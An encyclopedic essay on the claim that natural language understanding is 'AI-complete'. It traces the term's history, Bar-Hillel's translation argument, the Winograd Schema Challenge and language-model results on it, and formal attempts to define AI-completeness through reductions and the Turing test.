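# Natural language understanding as an AI-complete problem, and what fluent language models did to the claim

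## What "AI-complete" means and the argument built on it

Natural language understanding is the task of working out what text or speech means, well enough to act on it or answer questions about it. From the 1980s onward, many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) called this task "AI-complete". They meant that a machine could match people at it only if the machine also had general intelligence, the ability to handle most cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Many expected language to be among the last things machines would master. By the early 2020s, however, large language models (neural networks trained on vast bodies of text to predict the next word) were producing fluent prose on almost any subject while still failing at many tasks that people find easy. Whether this refuted the claim depends on what "AI-complete" meant, and researchers did not all use the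 term in the same way.

### The model: NP-completeness

The term is modeled on "NP-complete", from the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems take to solve. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check. For example, a finished sudoku takes a minute to check, even though a hard one can take an evening to solve and nobody knows a method that stays quick as the grid grows. "Quick" here means in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

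Some problems in NP have the further property that every other problem in the class can be translated into them by a quick mechanical procedure. Exam timetabling, for example, can be translated into a problem about colouring dots. A university has to fit its exams into ten time slots so that no student sits two at once. We can draw a dot for each exam and join two dots with a line whenever some student takes both exams. The task is then to colour the dots with ten colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Each colour stands for a time slot, so a successful colouring gives a timetable. A fast program for colouring dots could therefore be used to solve the timetabling problem quickly too.

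Colouring of this kind is NP-complete because it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. A fast method for colouring would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that some 21 problems have this property. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy hoped to follow that precedent for AI.

The term "AI-complete" adapts NP-completeness by replacing NP with the tasks that take human intelligence, and colouring with language. Karp wrote down translations between problems, but the people who first called language AI-complete had no procedure for turning a problem in, say, vision into a problem in language. The earliest formal attempt that Yampolskiy reviews dates from 2003. Until then, the term expressed a judgement about difficulty, without a proof.

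Borrowing the term "complete" from complexity theory also left unclear whether solving language would lead to the rest of human-level intelligence or require it first. In complexity theory, a complete problem is interesting because of what follows from solving it. But under the Jargon File's *AI-complete* entry, the best-known definition, a solution to such a problem "presupposes" the synthesis of human-level intelligence. Nobody had to choose between the two readings while no machine came near human-level language, because both rule out a machine that keeps human-level language for long without the rest.

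### History of the term

Fanya Montalvo, a Mexican computer scientist, is usually credited with coining the term "AI-complete". According to the biographical entry *Fanya Montalvo*, she earned a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1976 and later worked at MIT and Digital Equipment Corporation, among other places. The evidence for the attribution is second-hand, and Yampolskiy takes both it and a date in the 1980s from Wikipedia. The usual reference for the attribution is a 1988 conference paper by John Mallery on the possible role of artificially intelligent computers in thinking about foreign policy, which the paper also proposed as AI-complete.

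Erik Mueller had already used the term in a 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming. An earlier paper, *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming* (Mueller and Dyer, 1985), had treated daydreams as a way of rehearsing plans and learning from failures, and had presented DAYDREAMER, a program that generated scenarios from a memory of past experiences. In the thesis, Mueller called daydreaming "one more AI-complete problem", because anyone who could solve one problem in AI could, he argued, solve all the others. This explicitly gives "complete" the sense it has in "NP-complete", and the words "one more" suggest that Mueller expected readers to know the term.

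The term reached a wider public through the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang that Raphael Finkel began at Stanford in 1975. The glossary's *Revision History* lists the AI laboratories of MIT and Stanford among its sources. According to an older version of that history, Eric Raymond revived and greatly enlarged the glossary in June 1990, after a seven-year gap. By March 1991 it had an entry for "AI-complete", with two examples: seeing as well as a human, and understanding and speaking a natural language as well as a human. According to the entry, these problems might look modular, but "all attempts so far (1991)" had foundered on the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require. The 1993 and 2003 editions repeat this sentence with the year updated.

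In twelve years, the editors changed only the date in that sentence. This is weak evidence about the state of research, because the File is a slang dictionary (it glosses the term as "just too hard") and updating a date takes no thought. Still, an editor who had seen a machine handle ordinary conversation would presumably have changed more.

Stuart Shapiro stated the idea more soberly in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* in 1992. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Shapiro reasoned that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. He made the same claim about vision and about knowledge representation combined with reasoning, and he saw all of AI as involving problem solving.

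### Bostrom's statement of 2014

The most quoted version is on page 14 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Citing Shapiro, Bostrom reports that people now often think of common sense and natural language understanding, at a fully human level, as AI-complete. He adds that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would in all likelihood already have an AI that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or would be "but a very short step from such a general capability".

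Bostrom's wording is more careful than most later paraphrases. He introduces the view as a common opinion and adds "in all likelihood". The claim also applies only to a high level of understanding, so it doesn't cover a machine that understands language fairly well, or one that writes beautifully but understands little.

On the same page, Bostrom describes a similar belief that had proved wrong. People once supposed, "perhaps not unreasonably", that a computer would need a high degree of general intelligence to play chess at grandmaster level. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a program of that strength would bring us "within an ace" of a machine far cleverer than any human. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat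 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using a special-purpose search algorithm on fast hardware, and it could only play chess. Bostrom speculates that a surprisingly simple algorithm might also be enough for general reasoning, or for some key ability involved in programming, but he does not explicitly extend this to language.

A defender of the claim about language can reply that a chess position can hold only a little information, whereas a question in English can be about anything. Yampolskiy leaves chess out of the AI-complete class for roughly this reason. The chess episode is a reason to be wary of expert intuition, but it does not settle whether the same intuition was wrong about language.

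### Three claims under one label

Discussions of language as AI-complete tend to run together three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

One is the claim that no machine can understand language as well as an adult without general intelligence. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, as it stood in July 2022, illustrated this with translation. To translate as well as a person, a machine has to read and write both languages, follow the author's argument, know what the text is about and reproduce what the author intended, all at once. A machine that understood language as well as an adult but had large gaps in its other abilities would refute the claim. Fluency alone would not, because fluency means producing grammatical, fitting text, whether or not the producer understands it. Fluency and understanding are easy to confuse. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*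 (2021) recalls that a 2010 promotion credited Watson, IBM's quiz-show computer, with understanding natural language "with all its ambiguity and complexity", but Watson then failed badly in medicine.

Another claim, which can be tested with dates alone, is that language will come last. This does not follow from dependence alone. If language requires general intelligence, human-level language cannot arrive first, but the two could arrive together, and early. Shapiro's list also includes vision, so it does not single out language. People usually took the claim about order to cover the partial skills along the way as well, and dependence implies nothing about those. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an explainer on AI risk, shows which order seemed natural. In its hypothetical timeline, AI starts out good at a few simple games and gets better at tasks like translation and driving between 2020 and 2050.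 By 2047 some systems seem vaguely like a young child, and in late 2065 they still fall short of a smart adult. The timeline was offered as an illustration of one possible speed of progress, not as a forecast.

The remaining claim is that one method, learning statistical patterns from text, will never produce understanding. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came close to this claim in 2022, in remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult For AI*. He said that OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 "certainly does not understand what it's talking about", and that a driverless car that has memorized many traffic situations still doesn't understand what it needs to about the world.

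One can accept dependence and reject the claim about method, because statistical learning, pushed far enough, might yield general intelligence and language along with it. One can also accept the claim about method and reject dependence. Many linguists who doubted that statistics could teach grammar regarded it as a specialised and partly inborn faculty, which is close to the modular picture of language that the Jargon File entry rejects. Two camps could therefore agree that a statistical machine would not master language while disagreeing about what language is. Bostrom did not dismiss statistical methods in *Superintelligence*, which describes machine translation as imperfect but already good enough for many uses, and notes that programmers were building it from patterns in bilingual texts without having to speak either language.

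### The objection to self-improving AI

The claim about dependence also supplies a premise for an argument about whether AI could ever take over the work of building better AI.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improved AI system helps to make the next. Good described such a sequence in 1965, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later coined the term "seed AI" for the machine that begins it. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by this process. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes it as a speculative event in which an AI gains the ability to improve itself and soon exceeds the human brain "by many orders of magnitude".

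Self-improvement could happen without an explosion. Bostrom relates the two through a short formula, which Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, reproduces:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" applied to improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to further improvement. Suppose the system does its own research, so that O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and intelligence grows at a steady rate. If R rises faster than I, each gain takes longer than the last, so progress slows even though the machine keeps improving itself. Wilks, a researcher on language and computers, called the formula "decorative rather than quantitative". That is fair, since there is no agreed way to measure O or R, but the cases show why self-improvement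 and an intelligence explosion need separate names.

Either way the process needs a first machine, good enough to improve AI and still simple enough for people to build. The objection is that no such machine exists short of full human ability. In steps:

1. AI research needs natural language. A researcher has to read papers, grasp what colleagues want and turn loosely worded aims into working programs.
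2. Understanding language well enough for this needs full general intelligence.
3. Full general intelligence in a machine is impossible, or at best remote.
4. So no partly capable machine can start improving itself, and self-improving AI is impossible or remote too.

The first half of the conclusion follows from steps 1 and 2 alone. Step 3 adds the pessimism about timing.

This chain is a reconstruction from parts published separately, and no published work seems to set it out as one argument.

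Yampolskiy makes a claim close to step 1. He defines programming as turning a natural-language description into code that meets all its requirements, including the unspoken ones. A student told to write a program that plays tic-tac-toe, for example, knows that it should not take an hour over each move. Yampolskiy classed the task as at least as hard as any AI-complete problem, and observed in 2012 that no program could do it outside narrow domains. Participants in the *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, made the point informally. One held that most programming is translating a human description of a problem into a computer's. Another thought that deciding what a program needs to do would take human-level AI, but that coding and debugging would not. This second view weakens step 1, because a machine that codes well to human instructions could speed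 up AI research without being able to direct it.

Step 2 is the claim about dependence, and Shapiro's encyclopedia article is the natural citation for it.

In step 3, the word "impossible" has weak support, and "remote" was much easier to defend. William Rapaport argues in his draft *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical proof could show some part of cognition to be beyond computation. He adds that no such proof is as generally accepted as the halting problem proof, which shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Bostrom found it "surprisingly hard" to think of any significant thinker who had denied that machine superintelligence is possible. But he defines superintelligence by performance and leaves aside whether a machine would truly understand anything, which some philosophers deny.

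Wilks probably comes nearest to the full objection. In the 2019 lecture, Wilks argued that Watson lacked abilities anyone would demand of a superintelligence, such as understanding the texts it processed. Wilks called that the key intellectual problem and judged superintelligence "highly unlikely to come about in the way Bostrom imagines". But Wilks did not argue that a machine must understand language before it can improve itself. The lecture's case against Bostrom rests mostly on other grounds, including that there is no reason why a faster machine should become a better one.

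Bostrom reported something very like step 2 without objecting to it, and still took an intelligence explosion seriously. These positions are consistent. If adult-level language comes only with general intelligence, or just before it, a sceptic who thinks such language is far off will conclude that self-improving AI is far off too. But anyone who sees a machine acquire adult-level language has to conclude that the rest, including self-improving AI, is close.

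## Why understanding a sentence seemed to need general knowledge

Shapiro's premise, that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, comes from an older argument about ambiguity. Most common words have more than one meaning, and many sentences have more than one possible structure. In "Anna ate the cake with a fork", the last three words describe how she ate, while in "Anna ate the cake with cherries", the last two describe the cake. Grammar allows either reading of both sentences. Readers use what they know about forks and cherries to choose the right one, usually without noticing the ambiguity. Since people can talk about anything, any fact about the world might be needed to understand some sentence.

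### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who had worked on machine translation, gave the argument its best-known example in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In a story of four short sentences, Little John looks for his toy box, finds it, and is very happy. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen."

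For simplicity, Bar-Hillel gave "pen" two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A translator has to choose between them, because the target language will almost certainly have different words for the two. Both readings are grammatical, but an English speaker picks the playpen at once because a toy box is far too big to fit inside a writing pen but fits easily in a playpen. The story never mentions these sizes, and the dictionaries in translation programs did not list them.

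Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped launch research on machine translation, had suggested that a word's meaning becomes unambiguous once one can see enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for intelligent readers, who use what they already know. A machine could store the whole book and still have no information about the size of a toy box. Noting which words tend to occur together does not help either. A program that chooses the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrongly.

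Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this "utterly chimerical", since it would take a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw these inferences when a person would. The machine therefore needed reasoning as well as facts, which leads the argument from translation towards AI-completeness.

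Bar-Hillel didn't know how often such sentences occur, and conceded that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as some occurred, a translation of human quality would need a human editor. He also warned against being impressed by partial success. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of English words. A program that settles all but four words, and leaves three options for each of those, cuts the number to 81. But those four words may be the ones that depend on knowledge of the world, so the job may be further from done than it looks. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and thought a few percent could never be done.

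The example strongly supports the claim that the reader needs to know about sizes, but it is much weaker evidence that no machine could know about them. Bar-Hillel inferred that mostly because he thought it hopeless to write everything down. He also shifts between "the foreseeable future" and a claim about every "imaginable program". Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully autonomous translation would "never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

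American funders were losing confidence for more practical reasons. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences set up in 1964, saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that sponsors had already grown pessimistic and cut their spending in the four or five years before ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report often blamed for the field's collapse. The committee weighed cost and quality and did not add to the argument about meaning.

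Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, carried out typed English commands about coloured blocks on a simulated table. The program could often work out which block "it" referred to by checking where everything was. In effect, Winograd had written Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia for one very small world. The approach worked because the program had a complete record of the table, and nobody had such a record of anything much larger.

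### Pronouns, hints and metaphors

Winograd's 1972 book on the program contains the other famous example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If we change "feared" to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain the choice by what readers know about motives. A council might refuse a permit because it fears violence or because the marchers advocate violence. A council that favoured violence would not have either reason to refuse. The pen sentence needed one fact about sizes, but this one requires knowledge of politics and of why people do things. Sometimes the text doesn't mention the referent. In "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", another example from Kocijan and colleagues,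 "they" means the hospital staff.

Implied meaning relies on the same sort of knowledge. A guest who says it is cold in here may be asking the host to shut the window. The words only describe the temperature, so the host has to work out what the guest wants and what would bring it about. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, say that indirect requests, sarcasm and presupposition all depend on such unstated background. Metaphor requires further knowledge. An object that won't fit in a container won't fit in a smaller one either, and Kocijan and colleagues point out that people apply this rule to trophies and suitcases and, metaphorically, to data in a computer's memory or an article with a word limit. To follow the metaphor, a reader has to know which parts of the rule carry over and, for instance, that turning an object sideways to make it fit has no equivalent for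 an overlong article.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed turning Winograd's example into an exam. Levesque wanted a replacement for the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, because contestants could do well there with jokes and evasions. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, set out the full design. The standard item is this:

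*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.*

A contestant who reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" has to say what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema. Both sentences mention the same two things or people and use a pronoun that could refer to either, and changing one word reverses the answer. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so guessing scores 50%. A pass meant close to 100%, since people should find the answers obvious.

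The pairing was the main defence against statistical tricks. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will choose the same noun in both sentences of a pair, so it will get one right and one wrong. The same goes for any cue that does not depend on the special word. To block cues that do depend on it, Levesque and colleagues ruled out pairs such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant/carcinogenic", in which only the women could be pregnant. In a sentence about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because it is going "so fast", they changed the racecar to a delivery truck, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They hoped this would make the test "Google-proof", so that access to a huge body of text would be of little help. They believed a successful program would need commonsense knowledge about space, time, emotions and much else,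 though their rules allowed any method.

Good Winograd schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, one of the designers, wrote about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences.

For several years the test looked as hard as its designers had hoped. At the only formal contest, in 2016, six programs attempted a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems, mostly from published writing and not in the paired form. The best scored 58%. In 2018 a program that searched the web for evidence scored 57.1% on the standard set, the first better-than-chance result on the whole set. According to Kocijan and colleagues, another program from this period solved 84.2% of the schemas when people prepared the sentences and background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared them. Its reasoning procedure worked well enough once it had the facts, which suggests that the difficulty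 lay in supplying them, much as Bar-Hillel would have expected.

Language models avoided this obstacle, since nobody has to write down facts about trophies to use them. In the simplest method, a researcher replaces the pronoun with each candidate and checks which version the model rates as more probable. Scores rose from 63.7% in 2018 to 90.1% in November 2019. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reached the higher score in *WinoGrande* by further training RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, on a large new set of similar problems.

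They had built that set, WinoGrande, because they suspected that the old one was too easy. Paid online workers wrote pairs of sentences, and other workers checked them. An algorithm then looked for hidden regularities by representing each problem as a list of numbers taken from a language model, training 64 simple classifiers on random samples of the problems, and testing them on the rest. A problem became a candidate for removal if the classifiers got it right more than 75% of the time, and the process ran again on what was left. In one of the removed problems, William climbs beginners' walls and Jason climbs advanced ones "because he was very weak". A program can solve it by matching the unflattering word to the unflattering description. Of about 44,000 problems, 12,282 remained.

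The table combines results from Sakaguchi and colleagues and from Kocijan and colleagues.

| Year | System | Original schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Web search with rules | 57.1% | 49.6% |
| 2018 | Early language models, combined | 63.7% | 50.9% |
| 2019 | BERT (Google), trained on similar pronoun problems | 72.2% | 51.0% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
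| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | T5 (Google), trained on WinoGrande and other commonsense sets | – | 91.3% |
| – | People | 92.1–96.5% | 94.0% |

WinoGrande therefore remained unsolved for about two years. It was also less strict than the original test. Kocijan and colleagues found that the filter had often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, so more than half of the surviving problems had no twin. The filter also missed some clues that gave away the answer. In one item, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had "terrible nerves".

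### Did the models gain the knowledge, or did the items leak clues?

One study found that simple associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 original sentences. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more than trees. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, later looked for subtler clues by deleting the two candidate answers from each sentence, which left fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande, still got both halves of a pair right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This test doesn't fully rule out general knowledge, because the model still had to choose between "trophy" and "suitcase", and anyone who knows that things go into suitcases has a good chance of reconstructing the sentence.

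The other results in the same study make it hard to attribute the whole score to clues. Without the 37 association items, RoBERTa's accuracy barely changed, falling from 89.7% to 89.5%. When Elazar and colleagues gave credit only for getting both halves of a pair right, the score on the full set fell to 79.4%, which corresponds to one wrong answer in each of 28 pairs. The model chose the same candidate twice in those pairs, as if the special word made no difference, but switched correctly in the other 108. On the items without obvious associations, it did no better than guessing when given only the clause with the pronoun, but got 79% of pairs right when given the whole sentence. It was therefore using the relation between the two halves of the sentence, as the designers had intended.

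Elazar and colleagues were more worried about where the ability came from. They tested several language models that had not been trained on pronoun problems, and on WinoGrande the best got only 20.8% of pairs right, which is below chance. They concluded that models learned much of what they needed from thousands of practice problems, and that this method could not teach common sense in general. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2019, but it fits later ones less well. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on WinoGrande after seeing at most a few dozen examples, and GPT-4 scored 87.5%.

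Another worry about larger models is that they have already seen the answers. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) note in *WinoWhat* that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the original schemas. They found that memorization had little effect on results for WinoGrande. But when they reworded its sentences to put the missing word last, every model did worse, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%. They took this as a sign that the benchmark overstates the models' reasoning. Some of the drop may have come from a change in scoring, which used the probability of the words after the blank for the original sentences and the probability of the answer itself for the reworded ones.

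Knowledge learned for one task should help with others, and to some extent it did. After training on WinoGrande alone, RoBERTa scored 84.4% on a test of causes and effects, where the previous best was 76.4%. A typical question asks whether a man fell unconscious because an assailant hit him on the head or because the assailant took his wallet, so tricks with pronouns would not help. Sakaguchi and colleagues were encouraged but cautious, because that test might also have leaks. More recently, Gevers and Daelemans compared 23 openly available models and found that scores on commonsense benchmarks, including WinoGrande, predicted performance on only some related tasks. The scores were informative about how well models tracked false beliefs and judged whether a physical story makes sense, but they were poor predictors of which models would recognise sarcasm.

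Translation systems, Bar-Hillel's original subject, lagged behind. He, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested neural translation systems in *The Box is in the Pen* on 1,200 sentences that are ambiguous without common sense, each paired with a right and a wrong translation. The systems chose correctly at most 60.1% of the time, so the old problem was largely unsolved even though translations could be fluent. Liu, Wang and colleagues later confirmed in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that adding knowledge from pretrained language models helped.

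Overall, the evidence suggests that the models had acquired much real but patchy knowledge, along with some shortcuts. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, are harsher. They write that it was a mistake to assume that resolving pronouns requires commonsense knowledge, and that they had wrongly expected machines to solve the problem the way people do. They also observe that models that chose the right answer often could not pick out the right explanation for it. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that did not address understanding.

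Part of the ambiguity argument fails on either reading. If models resolved these sentences mostly through shortcuts, the sentences required less knowledge than everyone had supposed. If the models relied mostly on knowledge, Bar-Hillel was right about what the reader needs but wrong to think that a machine could get it only if someone compiled the encyclopedia.

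## Whether solving language would solve everything else

Bar-Hillel argued that understanding language requires knowledge of the world. The claim that language is AI-complete implies something more, that anyone who had a machine that understood language could, with little further work, get it to design a circuit or prove a theorem. The fact that readers need knowledge does not establish this. In complexity theory, researchers show that a problem is complete by reducing other problems to it, so the analogy with NP-completeness depends on whether anyone can reduce the other problems of AI to understanding language.

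### What a reduction has to do

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a way to solve A using something that solves B. The translation of exam timetabling into colouring is the simplest kind, with only one question to the solver. A Turing reduction is more permissive and can use the solver many times, choosing each question in light of earlier answers. Theorists call the solver an oracle. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), a paper on language understanding, treats the oracle as a black box that an ordinary computer can call as a subroutine, sending a query and getting back the answer.

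The procedure itself must have limited computing power. With unlimited time, it could try every possible timetable without consulting the oracle, and the reduction would show nothing about colouring. *Quantum Complexity* (2010) points out that, strictly speaking, a completeness claim must specify how much work the procedure may do, how often it may consult the oracle, and whether later questions may depend on earlier answers. For NP-completeness, the procedure must run in polynomial time and give the right answer on every input.

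For language, the oracle would be a machine that understands English perfectly. To show that understanding language is AI-complete, someone would have to write a modest program that solves circuit problems by sending English sentences to this machine, and do the same for every other task that takes human intelligence.

### A person inside the computer

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed a way to compare AI problems that nobody yet knows how to program. They let a computer call on a person for help and count how much the person has to do. They call this combination a human-assisted Turing machine, after the standard mathematical model of a computer. They then measure a problem's difficulty by two quantities, the person's effort and the machine's.

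Yampolskiy summarises several versions of the person in this model. In the simplest, the person answers certain yes-or-no questions correctly in a fixed time. In other versions, the time grows with the length of the question, the person answers correctly only with some probability, or the person's performance depends on a reward, because people do better when paid.

Suppose, for example, that a machine taking a Turing test has to keep up a conversation of 20 sentences and calls on a person for each reply. If the person remembers the conversation, the machine passes on 20 sentences in all. If the person forgets everything between calls, the machine must resend the whole transcript each time, which makes 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 sentences. The machine's work then grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, and so does the person's if reading time counts.

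According to the University of Illinois's description of the project, Amir complained that AI researchers had split such problems into pieces and solved the pieces in isolation. The new model was meant to relate the problems to one another. It does so only partly, because it measures how much work is left for the person but not which abilities the person uses. Naming the animal in a photograph and explaining a joke might each take one call to a person, but a machine that could explain jokes would not necessarily be able to recognise animals. Shahaf and Amir do give one true reduction, from understanding written language to understanding speech, in which text-to-speech software reads the text aloud, but it connects two forms of the same ability.

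They presented the paper in March 2007 at *COMMONSENSE 2007*, an AAAI symposium at Stanford that included an event in honour of John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence. A month later, McCarthy called the notion worthwhile "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete" in *AI-completeness*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics.

McCarthy's candidate for an AI-complete problem was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true whatever its terms refer to. Anyone who could always do this, and could also find examples of whatever was proved to exist, could solve any problem that can be written in that logic. Joe Shipman replied in the thread that the task looked AI-hard rather than AI-complete. An AI-hard problem, unlike an AI-complete one, need not belong to the class of problems that reduce to it. No program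 can decide validity in every case, so unless people can do things that no computer can, the task lies outside the class of problems that human intelligence can solve.

### The Turing test as the first complete problem

A formal definition of AI-completeness has to specify which problems are in the class. In a 2003 paper on computer security, Luis von Ahn and colleagues called a problem hard if some share of people can solve it, no current program can, and the AI community agrees that it is hard. Yampolskiy remarks that this decides which problems are hard by "democratic consensus". The definition also doesn't address whether solving one such problem would help with another.

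Yampolskiy bases his own definitions on a "human oracle", an imaginary function that takes a string of characters and returns another. It has two versions: HumanBest, which can do anything that any human mind can do, and HumanAverage, which returns the average answer of all human minds. He defines an AI problem as one that a human oracle can solve. It is AI-complete if a polynomial-time procedure can convert every other AI problem into it. A problem is AI-hard if an AI-complete problem reduces to it.

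Yampolskiy then argues that the Turing test is AI-complete, in these steps:

1. The test requires humanlike behaviour, which a human oracle produces by definition, so the test is an AI problem.
2. Any other AI problem consists of an input string that states the problem and an output string that states the solution.
3. A judge can use the input as a question in the test and the output as the expected answer.
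4. Copying a string takes very little time, so the conversion is polynomial.

The Turing test also reduces to question answering, since a program with access to a perfect question-answerer could pass the test by turning each of the judge's remarks into a question and returning the answer. This works only if questions may refer to earlier ones. Yampolskiy thought IBM's Watson could already handle questions that stand alone. Question answering reduces in turn to speech understanding, again by using text-to-speech software to convert the questions to speech.

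These later links are sound in outline, but they all depend on the first proof, in which the procedure only enters the problem and waits for an answer.

### A theorem turned into a conversation

Fermat's Last Theorem is a useful test case because it is easy to state and hard to prove. It states that for any power above the second, no two positive whole numbers raised to that power add up to a third raised to the same power. Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. Under Yampolskiy's recipe, a program would type "Please prove Fermat's Last Theorem" and print the reply. If the reply is a correct proof, the conversation partner could already do something that mathematicians who understood the question could not do for three and a half centuries.

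The partner could do less by only checking proofs, which is closer to ordinary reading. The program would generate every possible text and ask the partner whether each one is a valid proof. This procedure would far exceed the time limit. With 50 different characters, there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹, and Wiles's paper ran to more than a hundred pages.

Alternatively, the program could build the proof one character at a time. At each position, it tries the 50 possible characters and asks, "Is there a valid proof of at most 1,000 characters that begins like this?" This is a standard kind of reduction and takes at most about 50,000 questions. But the partner has to know whether a proof with a given opening exists, which is about as hard as finding one. For proofs in a formal language, that question is NP-complete.

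So either the program needs an impossible amount of time or the partner needs to be good at mathematics. As a compromise, the program could ask the partner which approach looks most promising, but answering that well takes a mathematician's judgement. Similarly, any careful reader can understand a request for a circuit that adds two numbers with as few components as possible, but most could not design one. Alan Turing warned in 1950 that it is false, though often useful, to assume that once a mind takes in a fact, all the fact's consequences occur to it at once.

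### Where the reduction breaks

The Turing test adds a further problem, because it rewards humanlike answers rather than correct ones. In Turing's paper, an imagined contestant is asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it pauses for half a minute and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Both replies imitate a person well, but neither provides what the questioner asked for.

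Yampolskiy's two human oracles offer two ways around this problem, but neither rescues the strong claim. If the standard is HumanBest, the machine must answer like Wiles on number theory and like a leading surgeon on surgery, so a judge would soon notice that it was not one person. If the standard is HumanAverage, Fermat's Last Theorem is no longer an AI problem, since the average person cannot prove it. The test may then be complete, but only for what an average person can do. Yampolskiy uses both standards. He introduces the human oracle as the union of all minds, but when he reduces the Turing test to programming, he requires replies indistinguishable from those of "an average human". Katja Grace, the host of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, found the same ambiguity in "human-level AI", which does not specify which humans the machine has to match, or at which tasks.

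Any Turing test is also limited in length. *A Formalization of the Turing Test* (2010) calls two machines N-similar if they give the same replies to every series of up to N questions, and similar only if this holds for every N. A test with a fixed number of questions can at best show that two machines are N-similar. The philosopher Ned Block had used this limit to argue against the test in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in an hour. It would pass any test of up to an hour by looking up its replies, but would have none stored for anything typed after that.

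Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argues that the Aunt Bertha machine, which relies on memorised replies, could not fit in the universe. By Shieber's estimate, English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2⁶⁷⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, different conversations of 670 characters. The universe could store about 10²⁰⁰ bits, on a generous estimate. Speaking 670 characters takes less than a minute at normal speed, so a judge who may ask about anything could get past the memorised replies in that time. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more than estimated, about 800 words would be enough. The argument rules out the Aunt Bertha machine, but not a machine that converses well for an hour and then loses track of a month-long design project.

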